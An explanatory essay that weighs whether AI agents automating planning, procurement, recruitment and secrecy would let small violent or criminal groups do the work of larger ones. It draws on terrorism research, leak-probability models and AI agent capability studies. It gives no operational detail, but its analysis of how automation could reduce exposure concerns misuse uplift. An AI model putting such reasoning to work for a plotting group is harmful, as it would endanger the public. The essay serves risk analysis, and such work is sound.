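# How AI that automates coordination and logistics changes the harm small groups can do

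## What the question is and what its terms mean

An attack, a fraud or a smuggling run takes organising as well as skill. Somebody has to plan it, buy and move supplies, recruit participants and keep it secret. That work has usually needed many people, so a group of five could attempt less than a group of fifty. AI systems now do a good deal of the planning, correspondence and record-keeping in ordinary offices. The question is whether the same help would let five people who intend harm do what once took fifty.

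In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to matter most in routine work such as recruitment, propaganda, operational support and maintaining the organisation. Public debate about AI and terrorism often focuses instead on catastrophic attacks, autonomous weapons and engineered pathogens. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that AI lets individuals and small groups perform tasks that used to take more people, expertise, time and money, but that it "does not replace organizational infrastructure", since advanced operations need trust, financing and real-world experience. Both claims can be true if AI takes over only some organising work, and the dispute is then about which work that is. Their forecast is informed by how terrorist groups adopted earlier technologies,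 and they did not measure what any group has gained from AI.

### Terms

A *small group* is anywhere from one person to a few dozen people acting without a state's resources. Its *effective size* is the number of people without AI who would be needed to do the same work in the same time. If a job would take W person-days without AI and the group finishes it in T days, its effective size for that job is roughly W divided by T. For example, if a five-person conference firm uses AI to get through 200 person-days of bookings, letters and invoices in ten days, its effective size for that work is twenty.

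This calculation works only for jobs that people could have divided among themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each. Debugging a complicated system is harder to divide, because each repair uncovers the next fault and only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can make sense of it. Fifty people may be no quicker at that than five. When an AI system does such a job in a day, there is no clear equivalent in number of people.

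*Coordination* means dividing work among people or machines, scheduling it, passing on information and checking results. *Logistics* means obtaining, paying for, moving and maintaining the things and services an operation needs. *Technical knowledge* means knowing how a weapon, tool or exploit (a way of using a software flaw) works and how to make it.

*Uplift* is how much more a person or group achieves with AI than with the other means available to them. Someone who already has a search engine, a manual and a well-informed friend gains less than someone who has none of these, so a figure for uplift means little unless we know what the comparison was. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had the same job, making a script for training AI models run faster, and was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus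 4.6. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it measured only the uplift of the newer model over the older one.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or email. A language model without tools can draft a letter to a supplier, but an agent can also send it, read the reply and pay the deposit. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes agents by three properties. Autonomy is how far the agent gets without further instruction. Goal complexity is its ability to break a large aim into steps and adapt the plan over time. The action space is what its tools allow it to do, so even a highly autonomous agent cannot pay anyone without access to a bank account.

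A *bottleneck* is a step that limits the whole operation because nobody can speed it up. *Exposure* is the chance that someone discovers a plot through a member, a purchase, a message or a record. *Safeguards* are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that AI companies use to limit misuse. They are least effective on an *open-weight model*, one that anyone can download and run, because its maker cannot monitor or stop its use. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generating models of this kind on the sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026, but the count doesn't measure their quality.

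### Four kinds of organising work

Coordination and logistics are part of everything a group does, so it helps to sort the work by purpose into four functions. The conference firm performs a harmless version of each.

- **Planning** is deciding what has to happen, in what order and by whom. The firm works out that the hall must open before the caterers arrive, and redraws the day when a speaker cancels.
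- **Procurement** is getting hold of goods and services. The firm compares quotes for 300 chairs, pays a deposit and chases the delivery.
- **Recruitment** is finding people, judging whether they will do and persuading them to commit. The firm needs twelve stewards who will actually turn up on a Sunday.
- **Operational security** is a group's effort to keep its members and plans from discovery. The firm's nearest equivalent is a surprise guest, whose name it tells only to the people who must know.

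Effective size can differ from one function to the next. An agent might write to five hundred possible stewards in an afternoon, work that would otherwise take a sizeable office, but it adds nobody the owner would trust with the keys. If two of the firm's five people can sign for its bank account, producing invoices faster doesn't give it a third signatory. A criminal crew could do the paperwork of twenty people and still have only five who will keep a secret or are willing to be present when something dangerous happens. A single figure for the group would mislead, since the function that grew least may limit what the group can do. The added capacity for paperwork may still matter if it spares the group from taking in outsiders who might talk.

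Organising also overlaps with technical knowledge. Suppose the firm asks a chatbot which sound system to hire for a hall with a bad echo. The answer draws on acoustics, which is technical, but it also decides what the firm hires, which is procurement. Byman and Subrahmanian's list of the planning work that AI can support includes itinerary planning and document drafting alongside weapon design. One way to separate the two kinds of help is to ask who would still need it. A lone sound engineer knows what to hire but could use organising help to find it, book it and get it to the hall. A large, well-run office with no engineer could handle those tasks but would need technical help to choose the system. Many real answers contain both kinds, and a study that scores the answer as a whole cannot show which one was useful.

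### More work, more attacks, more harm

Even a large gain in effective size would not determine what the group does with it. The group might get more work done, attempt more attacks, or cause more harm, and these outcomes are easy to confuse.

More work need not lead to more attacks. A group may spend the hours it saves on propaganda or on quarrelling with its rivals, and a group held back by fear or lack of money was never short of time. More attempts also need not mean more harm. Total harm is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average harm of a success. If AI doubles the number of attempts by encouraging beginners, and all the beginners fail, the success rate halves and total harm stays the same. Harm can also rise without more attempts, if a better-prepared group does more damage in each one.

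Byman and Subrahmanian place most of the difficulty late in this chain. They write that many attacks collapse through stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or logistical incompetence, and that AI cannot eliminate these constraints. They expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to dramatically increase sophisticated attacks. The four causes of failure may not be equally resistant to AI, however. An agent could probably fix some bad logistics, but probably not panic on the day of the attack. Police and intelligence services have AI too, so a group that does more work may also leave more evidence for them to find.

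### What AI agents could do at the end of 2026

Most of what researchers know about agents comes from software work. Stein, at the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of the downloads. Over those sixteen months, the share of use involving tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27 to 65 percent because of general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein inferred use from downloads and could not see whether anyone ran the tools. The increase is still relevant to logistics, which consists largely of actions like ordering and paying.

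The common measure of a single agent's ability is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time, based on how long the task takes human experts. It reflects how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can run unattended. By May 2026 the strongest models had reached the limit of the test, and METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier work.

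In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Newer models were nonetheless "borderline above the bar" on that task, whereas those from a year earlier were clearly below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar shortfall at the research institute Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own everyday tasks and found that none met the standard it sets for employees.

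Agents also work in teams, and this teamwork changed a lot during 2026. Anthropic's first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September, took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, and the team succeeded only after moving to a platform built for such work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering. Anthropic named one agent as lead and 999 as helpers, gave them a list of 60 statements to prove and a shared database, and left them to organise themselves. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log completed work, and finished in 28.7 hours.

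That is coordination in the full sense, and the agents did it themselves. Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, had expected that people would have to design such teams carefully, at least for a while, and would take time to learn how. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he changed his mind, writing that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do."

It is uncertain how far this carries over to organizing a conference, let alone a crime. A proof can be split into parts that a computer can check immediately, but no program can certify that a supplier is honest or that a recruit will turn up. The agents also started with 47 results proved in the earlier run. Larger teams are not always worth the cost. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared a single coding agent with one that delegated to helpers. The helpers raised the share of tests passed by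 only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks, and part of it came from checking the work more, which newer single agents increasingly do unprompted.

People remain involved even where agents are used heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. In the September figures, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and the top tenth used more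 than $7,000. A small group that replaces people with agents on that scale needs money instead, which may be just as hard to get.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A direct test would have two matched groups attempt the same crime, one with AI and one without. Running it would be unethical, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers can use theory to identify the steps that limit a group and infer what follows if AI removes them, but not to measure how often real groups run into those limits. Records of past terrorism show how group size has correlated with the number and deadliness of attacks, but most predate capable AI, and they omit plots that nobody discovered. Studies of criminal markets show what offenders did once they could rent help instead of recruiting it, which is only an analogy for AI.

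Experiments in lawful workplaces can isolate what AI adds to a team's output, but only among people who have no reason to fear arrest or betrayal by a colleague. Controlled tests of planning and acquisition can measure how much AI helps with a set task. They cannot measure harm, because they stop well short of an attack. AI companies' reports document real misuse, though only what a company detected on its own service and decided to publish. Case records of attackers who used AI seldom show whether they would have failed without it. Interviews with former fighters can show which jobs insiders found hard and whom they trusted with them, but interviewees may misremember, and those who agree to talk may not be typical of those who fought.

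## Why numbers limit a group, and what automation could change

Each person who joins a group can do some of its work, but can also steal, disobey, boast or go to the police. A lawful firm can manage these risks openly with contracts, auditors and courts. A covert group has none of those, so each extra member is a greater risk to it than to a firm. If AI could do members' work, a group might do more without growing, or do the same with fewer people. How much it gains depends on what made members a risk and on how much of the work still needs them.

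### Shapiro's dilemma

The best-known account of that problem is *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro. It draws on case histories, terrorist groups' internal documents and agency theory, the branch of economics about what goes wrong when one person acts on another's behalf. A leader who sends someone on a mission cannot watch him. The member may steal the money, or carry out an attack so brutal that the group loses its supporters. To prevent that, the leader asks for reports, checks expenses and sends instructions. Each of these leaves a document or a contact that police may be able to trace to the rest of the group. Letting members act on their own leaves less evidence, but the leader then has little control over what they do.

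Boing Boing (2013), summarising an article by Shapiro in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that successful leaders from the IRA to al-Qaeda kept detailed records of pay, plans and spending, so in many cases the organisation fell apart when its leaders were captured. Operating without close control was apparently worse, because it led to chaotic, self-defeating attacks.

The dilemma presumably sharpens as a group grows. A founder can supervise three old friends without writing anything down, but to manage thirty people he needs go-betweens and accounts. An AI agent that does a member's job would ease the dilemma by removing someone the leader would have had to supervise, although the agent's own logs may expose the group. Using an agent to help the leader supervise would not ease it, because all the members remain and the agent may add to the records.

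The economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) model the same tension formally in *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks*. They assume that sharing information widely makes a network more efficient but also more vulnerable to the police. How vulnerable depends on the police's resources, strategy and interrogation methods, so the best structure for the network depends on them too. They also assume that terrorist networks respond optimally, which real ones may not. The sociologist Nick Crossley notes that early academic work tended to expect covert networks to take particular shapes, but empirical studies have found that their structure varies.

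Groups in the same business can also balance efficiency and security differently. Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, simulated arrests in drug-trafficking networks with different priorities, and the networks differed in how well they held up over time. The need for secrecy therefore pushes groups to stay small but does not set a fixed limit on their size. A group that already accepts considerable exposure to get more done may keep its size and use AI to do even more.

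### Three models with invented numbers

Arithmetic shows why the pressure increases with size. The numbers below don't describe any real group, and the examples come from the conference firm.

In a group of *n* people, each person can pair up with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs who may need to talk is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Four people make 6 pairs and twenty make 190, so a group five times larger has almost 32 times as many possible conversations. These conversations take time in a firm, and in a covert group they are also dangerous. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes every conversation between plotters as a potential point of exposure to informants or surveillance.

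The figure of 190 is an upper limit. If nineteen people report to one manager and never to each other, only 19 pairs talk. But the manager then knows everyone, which brings back the problem Shapiro describes.

Suppose the firm tells its stewards a secret, the name of the surprise guest, and each steward has a 5 percent chance of letting it slip, whatever the others do. The chance that one steward keeps the secret is 0.95, so the chance that all *n* do is 0.95^*n*. More generally, if each person has a chance *p* of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

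| People | Pairs who may need to talk | Chance that at least one talks, at 5 percent each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 19 percent |
| 10 | 45 | 40 percent |
| 20 | 190 | 64 percent |
| 50 | 1,225 | 92 percent |

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used this expression to estimate how long large conspiracies could last. He treated it as the average number of leaks per year, φ, and calculated the chance of at least one leak within *t* years as 1 − e^(−*t*φ). For twenty people with a 5 percent chance each, his method gives 47 percent after one year instead of 64. When *p* is tiny, the two methods agree. Grimes wanted to show that certain popular conspiracy theories could not be true. He calculated that if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known of a faked moon landing, the chance of a leak would have passed 95 percent in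 less than four years. He concluded that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so because they have few members, not because their members are unusually discreet.

That conclusion is close to the argument about AI, but critics have challenged the model on several grounds. One is its assumption that leaks are independent. Ryan Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, argues that someone who has kept a secret for years is more likely to go on keeping it, and that powerful members can frighten others into silence. Grimes's model rules out both effects. His follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), which came before Ross's article, describes the process as memoryless, meaning that past silence has no effect on the chance of a leak. The assumption of independence matters for small groups. If, at the extreme, either everyone talks or nobody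 does, twenty stewards are no more likely to leak than one, and the figure of 64 percent falls to 5 percent. A group therefore gains less by shrinking the more its members' silence depends on shared loyalty or fear.

Another weakness is the value of *p*. Grimes estimated it from three exposed scandals. The lowest estimate, from the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, was about four in a million per person per year, and the highest, from the FBI's forensic laboratory, was about sixty times that. Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that exposed cases may be a biased sample, and that Grimes counted the staff of whole institutions as conspirators. The sampling bias could make the estimates too high, since members of undiscovered conspiracies may have been more discreet. Counting too many conspirators would make them too low, because if only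 a few hundred people at the agency knew the secret, each was far more likely to leak it than Grimes supposed.

For groups of a few dozen, how much replacing people with machines reduces the risk of a leak depends on this number. Ross calculates that with Grimes's lowest value, a conspiracy of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95 percent chance of a leak. At that rate, twenty people would leak roughly once in 12,000 years, and replacing most of them with machines would make no practical difference. People plotting violence presumably leak much more often, since police look for them and offer them deals, and Grimes's model leaves out discovery by outsiders. But nobody has a trustworthy figure, and the 5 percent used here is only an illustration.

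A conspiracy's risk of exposure depends on how long it must stay secret as well as how many people are in it. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. In Grimes's model, when *p* is small, halving the duration lowers the risk about as much as halving the membership. A study that counted only members could therefore miss part of AI's effect.

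The third model concerns the work itself. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same rule applies to any job in which only part of the work gets faster. If a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times faster. Suppose a conference takes ten days to prepare, with six spent organising letters, bookings and schedules and four spent moving furniture and meeting people. If AI makes the organising ten times faster, it takes 0.6 days and the whole job takes 4.6, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the organising took no time, the other work would still take four days, so the whole job can never become more than 2.5 times faster.

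Four people with such an AI could do the organising work of forty, but they would finish the whole job only as fast as about nine. The three models combined show a smaller effect than any one of them alone. A job that takes twenty people ten days requires 200 person-days. If the AI made 60 percent of the work ten times faster, the job would require 92 person-days, and ten people could finish it on time. In the table, going from twenty people to ten lowers the chance of a leak from 64 percent to 40 percent. For four people to finish in ten days, the AI would have to speed up about 89 percent of the work by the same factor.

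### The steps that stay slow

The strongest reply to the idea that AI lets a few people do the work of many is therefore that planning is not the only bottleneck. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a group with planning help still has to obtain materials, build what it needs and get it into place unnoticed. They call this the execution gap. As evidence, they note that instructions for making weapons have been freely available for decades without a surge in sophisticated attacks.

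This is good evidence that more than a lack of information held most people back. It is weaker evidence about agents, because they can carry out tasks that a manual can only describe, and Kempkey and colleagues expect them to narrow the gap. AI systems have already planned laboratory experiments and operated the equipment, and they can do much of the work of a computer intrusion. Kempkey and colleagues find agents least developed in physical deployment.

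The strength of this objection depends on the crime. Email fraud is mostly correspondence, so nearly all of it might speed up, while smuggling requires moving something across a border. The split between organising and physical work can also change, since hiring an outsider to do a physical job turns part of it back into organising, though it adds one more person who may talk. Amdahl's law also describes only delay. If a group fails because it can't do one necessary step, finishing the other steps sooner doesn't help.

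### The argument from ability and restraint

So far the restraint on a group has come from the cost of adding members. A more alarming argument starts from the kind of person who has the skill to do great harm. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), sets it out most fully. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the kind of system he is worried about. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Causing destruction on a large scale takes both the motive and the ability.
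2. Few people have had the ability, because it took long training and discipline.
3. Those people rarely have the motive, since the training tends to go with a stable character, a promising career and a lot to lose.
4. A sufficiently capable AI gives the ability to people without the training.
5. Some of the many people who would then have the ability also have the motive.

Sooner or later, then, one of them will use it. Amodei takes part of this argument from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier that new technologies would empower "extreme individuals". Amodei adds that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, so the few people who could do the most damage may be unusually unlikely to want to.

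Amodei supports this with a sketch of a typical molecular biologist and a few exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years while sending bombs. The biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei reasonably infers from their notoriety that such people are rare. But three famous cases cannot establish a correlation, and he does not count the skilled people who tried and failed, or who wanted to cause harm but never tried.

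The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar but more abstract argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a world in which anybody could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. That world would be in danger because states cannot reliably stop individuals in advance or cooperate with one another, and because in any large population a few people would want to cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless these conditions change. He does not claim to know whether AI brings us to that level.

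The formula for leaks also explains why both writers worry about very rare motives. Suppose each person able to carry out a catastrophic attack has a one in ten million chance of trying it in a given year. If a thousand people are able, the chance that at least one tries is about 0.01 percent. If ten million are able, it is 63 percent, even though each person is no more likely to try. These figures are invented and cover only attempts, most of which might fail.

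Amodei's argument is mainly about technical knowledge, but a point he makes about governments also bears on organising. He writes that autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be, which an autocracy run with AI would not face. Something similar should hold for a small group. Someone whose plan needs nineteen helpers has to find that many willing people, and any of them may refuse, argue or call the police. This restrains the group even if its leader has no scruples. An AI agent that took over the helpers' work would remove those opportunities for refusal, except where safeguards restored some of them.

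The best objection to the fourth step, in which AI supplies the ability, is that some skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and cannot fully write it down. Kempkey and colleagues argue that conflict zones give fighters practical knowledge they could not download, such as how to use a technology under pressure and fit it into existing tactics. They cite the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, who found that domestic plots were more likely to kill someone when returned foreign fighters took part. That fits the objection, although fighters who come home to plot may also be more committed than other people.

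Amodei responds by comparing a capable model to technical support that guides a caller through a repair, one fault at a time, over weeks or months. Such help could convey some of what a manual leaves out. He adds that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. How much this matters depends on the original chance, since doubling a 1 percent chance of success still leaves a 98 percent chance of failure. The disagreement is about how much skill can be taught through words and pictures, and it also applies to organising. For example, an experienced smuggler may notice that a supplier is lying but may not be able to explain how.

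Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is instead that the people AI would help most may not use it. A disturbed loner may have neither the interest nor the patience for a method that takes months. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and because ideological terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, have prepared for a long time. If an AI agent did the months of tedious organising, impatience would offer less protection, except where the tedious steps were physical.

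### The claim about ever-smaller groups

Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, argues that AI can matter even if the harm is not catastrophic. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, published on the national security site *War on the Rocks*, Fishman (2026) writes that AI, together with better robots, sensors and energy production, will let "ever-smaller groups of people" use targeted violence more effectively and from a distance. He discloses that his company sells safety services to AI developers.

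His case rests on three observations. First, AI has made mediocre programmers good and let people who cannot program build software, and he thinks that helping the less skilled matters as much as extending what the best can do. Second, terrorists are often less troubled by imprecision than armies are, so they can use cheaper and weaker systems, including open-weight models that no company monitors. Third, terrorists adopt new tools, though late. In 2007 Fishman and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was neglecting social media, and three years later its adoption was well under way.

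All this supports the view that a group of a given size will be able to do more, but it does not yet show that groups will shrink. A gang of ten whose members all become more capable might stay at ten or attract others. Fishman's argument also relies on machines that act at a distance, which would change a group's weapons as much as its organisation. He reasons from analogies and does not count groups or their members. He expects attacks using AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons within the next few years.

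Kempkey and colleagues are more cautious about organising. They judge that AI-enabled coordination is unlikely to raise the number, success or severity of terrorist attacks in the near term, but that there is a realistic possibility it will do so later. They have low confidence in this because they found no case in which AI enabled a form of coordination that was previously infeasible. They define coordination as cooperation between separate groups, which rivalry and mistrust hinder, so their doubts may not apply to a single cell whose members already trust one another. They also rate how sure they are that a risk will rise, not how much it will rise.

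The most serious objection to Fishman is that defenders gain too. Investigators can use AI to search seized records, companies can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems, and a tool everyone has need not favour the attacker. Amodei thinks the balance differs by field. He sees at least some hope that defence can keep up with attack in computer security, and even overtake it, if people invest in defence. In biology he expects the attacker to keep the advantage, because a disease spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment must be organised very quickly across large numbers of people. In a later essay he treats the cyber risks as already present and says biological ones may soon follow.

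The defence in his biological example is also a problem of coordination and logistics, so the same automation should help there. That help may come late, because Fishman remarks that terrorist groups adopt technology more slowly than students or Silicon Valley but faster than large government bureaucracies. Better tools for the police may also not make up for the loss of human sources. If most plots are discovered because somebody talks, and AI leaves fewer people who could talk, investigators will have less information to analyse with those tools. Bostrom's remedy is much stronger preventive policing and surveillance, which would greatly restrict liberty even if it worked.

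### Predictions

Historical evidence can help distinguish between some of these arguments. If the risk of exposure limits the size of groups, larger plots should have been discovered more often than smaller ones. If a shortage of people also limited the harm groups could do, large groups that stayed hidden should have done more harm than small ones. If lone attackers did as much damage as organised cells, that would suggest that labour was never the main constraint and that saving it will change little.

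Criminal markets from before capable AI offer a test. When offenders could rent a service instead of recruiting a specialist, crews should have become smaller or more productive, and they should then have been limited by whatever they couldn't rent. In lawful workplaces, one person with AI should match a small team at writing and planning, but fall short in work that depends on trust, physical presence or many people's cooperation.

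Amdahl's law implies that gains from AI should be largest in fraud and computer intrusion, and much smaller in physical attacks. Among physical attacks that fail, a smaller share should fail because of poor preparation, and a larger share because the group lacked materials, nerve or practical skill. If failures of every kind became rarer at the same rate, that would be evidence against the bottleneck objection.

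Amodei's argument implies that attackers who use AI will have less training than earlier attackers who did comparable harm. If unskilled people make more attempts but succeed less often, AI has given more people the confidence to try without the ability to succeed. Fishman's claim implies that the number of people behind a given kind of attack should fall over time. If automation helps groups hide, a smaller share of discovered plots should come to light through informers, and a larger share through purchases, messages and the records of AI systems.

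## What the record of terrorism shows about group size

Researchers have compared violent groups of different sizes by how often they attack, how often they succeed and how many people they kill. These comparisons show how much difference additional people have made, which is a starting point for judging how much difference additional AI labour might make.

### How often groups attack

Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, treat a terrorist organisation as a kind of factory whose output depends on the size of its workforce. They predicted that the time between attacks would be inversely proportional to membership, so a group twice as large would attack about twice as often. In their account, a larger organisation attacks more often because it has more cells preparing separate attacks at the same time, not because each cell works faster.

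Researchers studied attacks worldwide by 910 organisations between 1968 and 2008. The median wait between a group's first and second attacks was 124 days. It fell to 35 days after the twelfth attack and 21 days after the twenty-fifth. To check whether size was responsible, the researchers used experts' estimates that sorted organisations into four size classes, the smallest having up to 100 members. Only 80 organisations had both a size estimate and at least two deadly attacks in the years those estimates covered. Among these, the larger ones carried out more deadly attacks and waited less time between them.

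The shortening waits between attacks are weaker evidence than they seem, because only surviving groups reach a twenty-fifth attack. If those groups were quick from the start and slower groups broke up early, the median wait would fall without any group speeding up. Attacking could also make groups larger, since attacks bring publicity and recruits. Clauset and Gleditsch expect size and attacks to influence each other, and they built a simulation around that idea. In it, a cell prepares an attack, the attack draws recruits, and the recruits form new cells that prepare their own attacks.

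In the simulation, an organisation's growth depends on the number of recruits each attack brings, divided by the number of people a cell needs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cell needs six people and each attack brings three recruits. The organisation would then need two attacks to staff a new cell. If AI let three people do the work of six, it would need only one. The simulation leaves out the police, who might well respond to faster growth by acting sooner.

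Clauset and Gleditsch expected better tools to bring only modest gains, because people have to conceive, plan and carry out each attack. They wrote that "the production of terrorist events cannot be automated". They thought labour might matter less in attacks by computer, but that even these would probably not scale up "without advances in general artificial intelligence". Agents that organise their own work are such an advance, at least for attacks that consist of software. The original argument still mostly holds for physical attacks.

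### How many people an attack kills

The same study found no sign that large or experienced groups carry out deadlier attacks. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than a hundred of them killed 5.1. After accounting for how often groups attacked, Clauset and Gleditsch found no significant relation between a group's size and the death toll of its worst attack.

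Deaths per attack roughly follow a power law, meaning the chance of an attack killing *x* people is proportional to *x*^−α, where α is a constant. Most attacks kill few people or none, but very deadly ones are far more common than a bell curve would predict. The curve was about the same for groups at every level of experience, so a group that attacks more often is more likely to carry out an extremely deadly attack, even if its attacks are no better organised than before. If one attack in a hundred killed more than fifty people, a group that carried out ten attacks would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one that deadly, and a group that carried out a hundred would have a 63 percent chance.

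Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), in *The Nature of the Beast*, found that larger organisations killed more people in total. Clauset and Gleditsch argue that this is because larger organisations attack more often, not because each attack is deadlier.

Size may also matter less than it first appears. In *Friends, Enemies, and Rivals*, a 2013 conference draft, Asal, Phillips and Rethemeyer modelled how many people each of 580 organisations killed per year from 1998 to 2007. In their best-fitting model, moving up one size class, or roughly a tenfold increase in membership, was associated with only about an eighth more deaths. One additional rival group was associated with over a quarter more, and involvement in smuggling with almost 50% more. The researchers counted groups of unknown size as small, which could hide part of the real effect of size.

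Besides having more labour, large groups are more likely than small ones to have money, allies, experience and territory where they can train without interference. The effects of these advantages on lethality are hard to separate. Asal and Rethemeyer found in 2008 that controlling territory predicted lethality and that a group's age did not, while the later draft found the reverse. If part of the advantage of size comes from territory or experience, a small group that used AI to do the work of a large one would not gain that part.

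The smallest size class is also a problem because it includes both lone attackers and groups of ninety. Comparing lone attackers with organised groups addresses the question more directly. Phillips (2015), in *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, compared attacks in fifteen developed countries between 1970 and 2010. In *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly* (2016), his summary for the politics site Good Authority, he reports that the average group attack killed almost one person and the average lone attack about half as many. One reason may be that lone attackers must do every part of the work themselves, as Lawfare's *Wolves Who Are Lonely* notes.

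In the United States, however, lone attackers were usually deadlier than groups. Phillips argues that unusually strong American counterterrorism makes organised attacks hard to carry out, but that a person who communicates with nobody is much harder to stop. He suggests that easier access to powerful weapons may be one reason American lone attackers also kill more people than those elsewhere. Turner, Chermak and Freilich (2021) found a similar result in *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*, and the difference was clearest when they counted injuries as well as deaths.

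All these comparisons are complicated by differences in whether attackers intend to kill. According to a commentary published by the LSE, most terrorist attacks kill nobody and some movements try not to kill. A group that burns empty buildings will have a low death toll however many members it has. American lone attackers may look deadlier partly because more of them set out to kill. But they show that one person can cause many deaths with very little organisation, and such a person would gain little from an AI that helps with organising.

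### How often plots succeed

Larger terrorist plots in the United States have failed less often than smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect if every additional member added to the risk of exposure. *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), a brief from START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, covers 504 plots between 1980 and 2015. The researchers counted everyone who took part in the planning, including people whom prosecutors never charged, and every known preparatory act, such as a meeting or a purchase. They classed a plot as successful if the plotters carried it out at least partly.

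| | Plots | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| One participant | 205 | 50 percent |
| Two or three participants | 132 | 61 percent |
| Four or more participants | 138 | 73 percent |
| Up to two known preparatory acts | 147 | 68 percent |
| Three to five acts | 64 | 61 percent |
| Six to ten acts | 50 | 54 percent |
| More than ten acts | 81 | 23 percent |

In the table, larger groups succeeded more often, even though more preparation was associated with failure and larger groups prepare more. According to IUPUI, a university in Indianapolis, 52 percent of the incidents planned by four or more people involved at least six preparatory acts, whereas 54 percent of those planned by one person involved two or fewer. START's researchers suggest that larger groups succeed more often because dividing the preparations among several people makes each of them less conspicuous, but they call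 this explanation "largely conjecture".

The type of crime is at least as likely an explanation. Environmental and far-left extremists were responsible for 210 of the 504 plots, and such movements have mostly damaged property. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023), a larger study of American plots from 1990 to 2021, found that 76 percent of property crimes achieved their aim, compared with 9 percent of plots to kill or injure four or more people. People acting alone or in small, isolated cliques were the most likely to attempt mass-casualty attacks. START's figures may therefore reflect groups choosing easier crimes rather than being better at hard ones.

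Jensen and colleagues tried to separate these effects for violent plots with a statistical model that accounted for the target, the difficulty of the plot and how police found out about it. In this model, acting alone made no significant difference to success. Each additional connection a plotter already had in their extremist network raised the odds of success by 26 percent, but plotters who tried to recruit had odds 82 percent lower than those who did not. Because the model counted connections separately, their estimated effect may include part of the advantage of belonging to a group.

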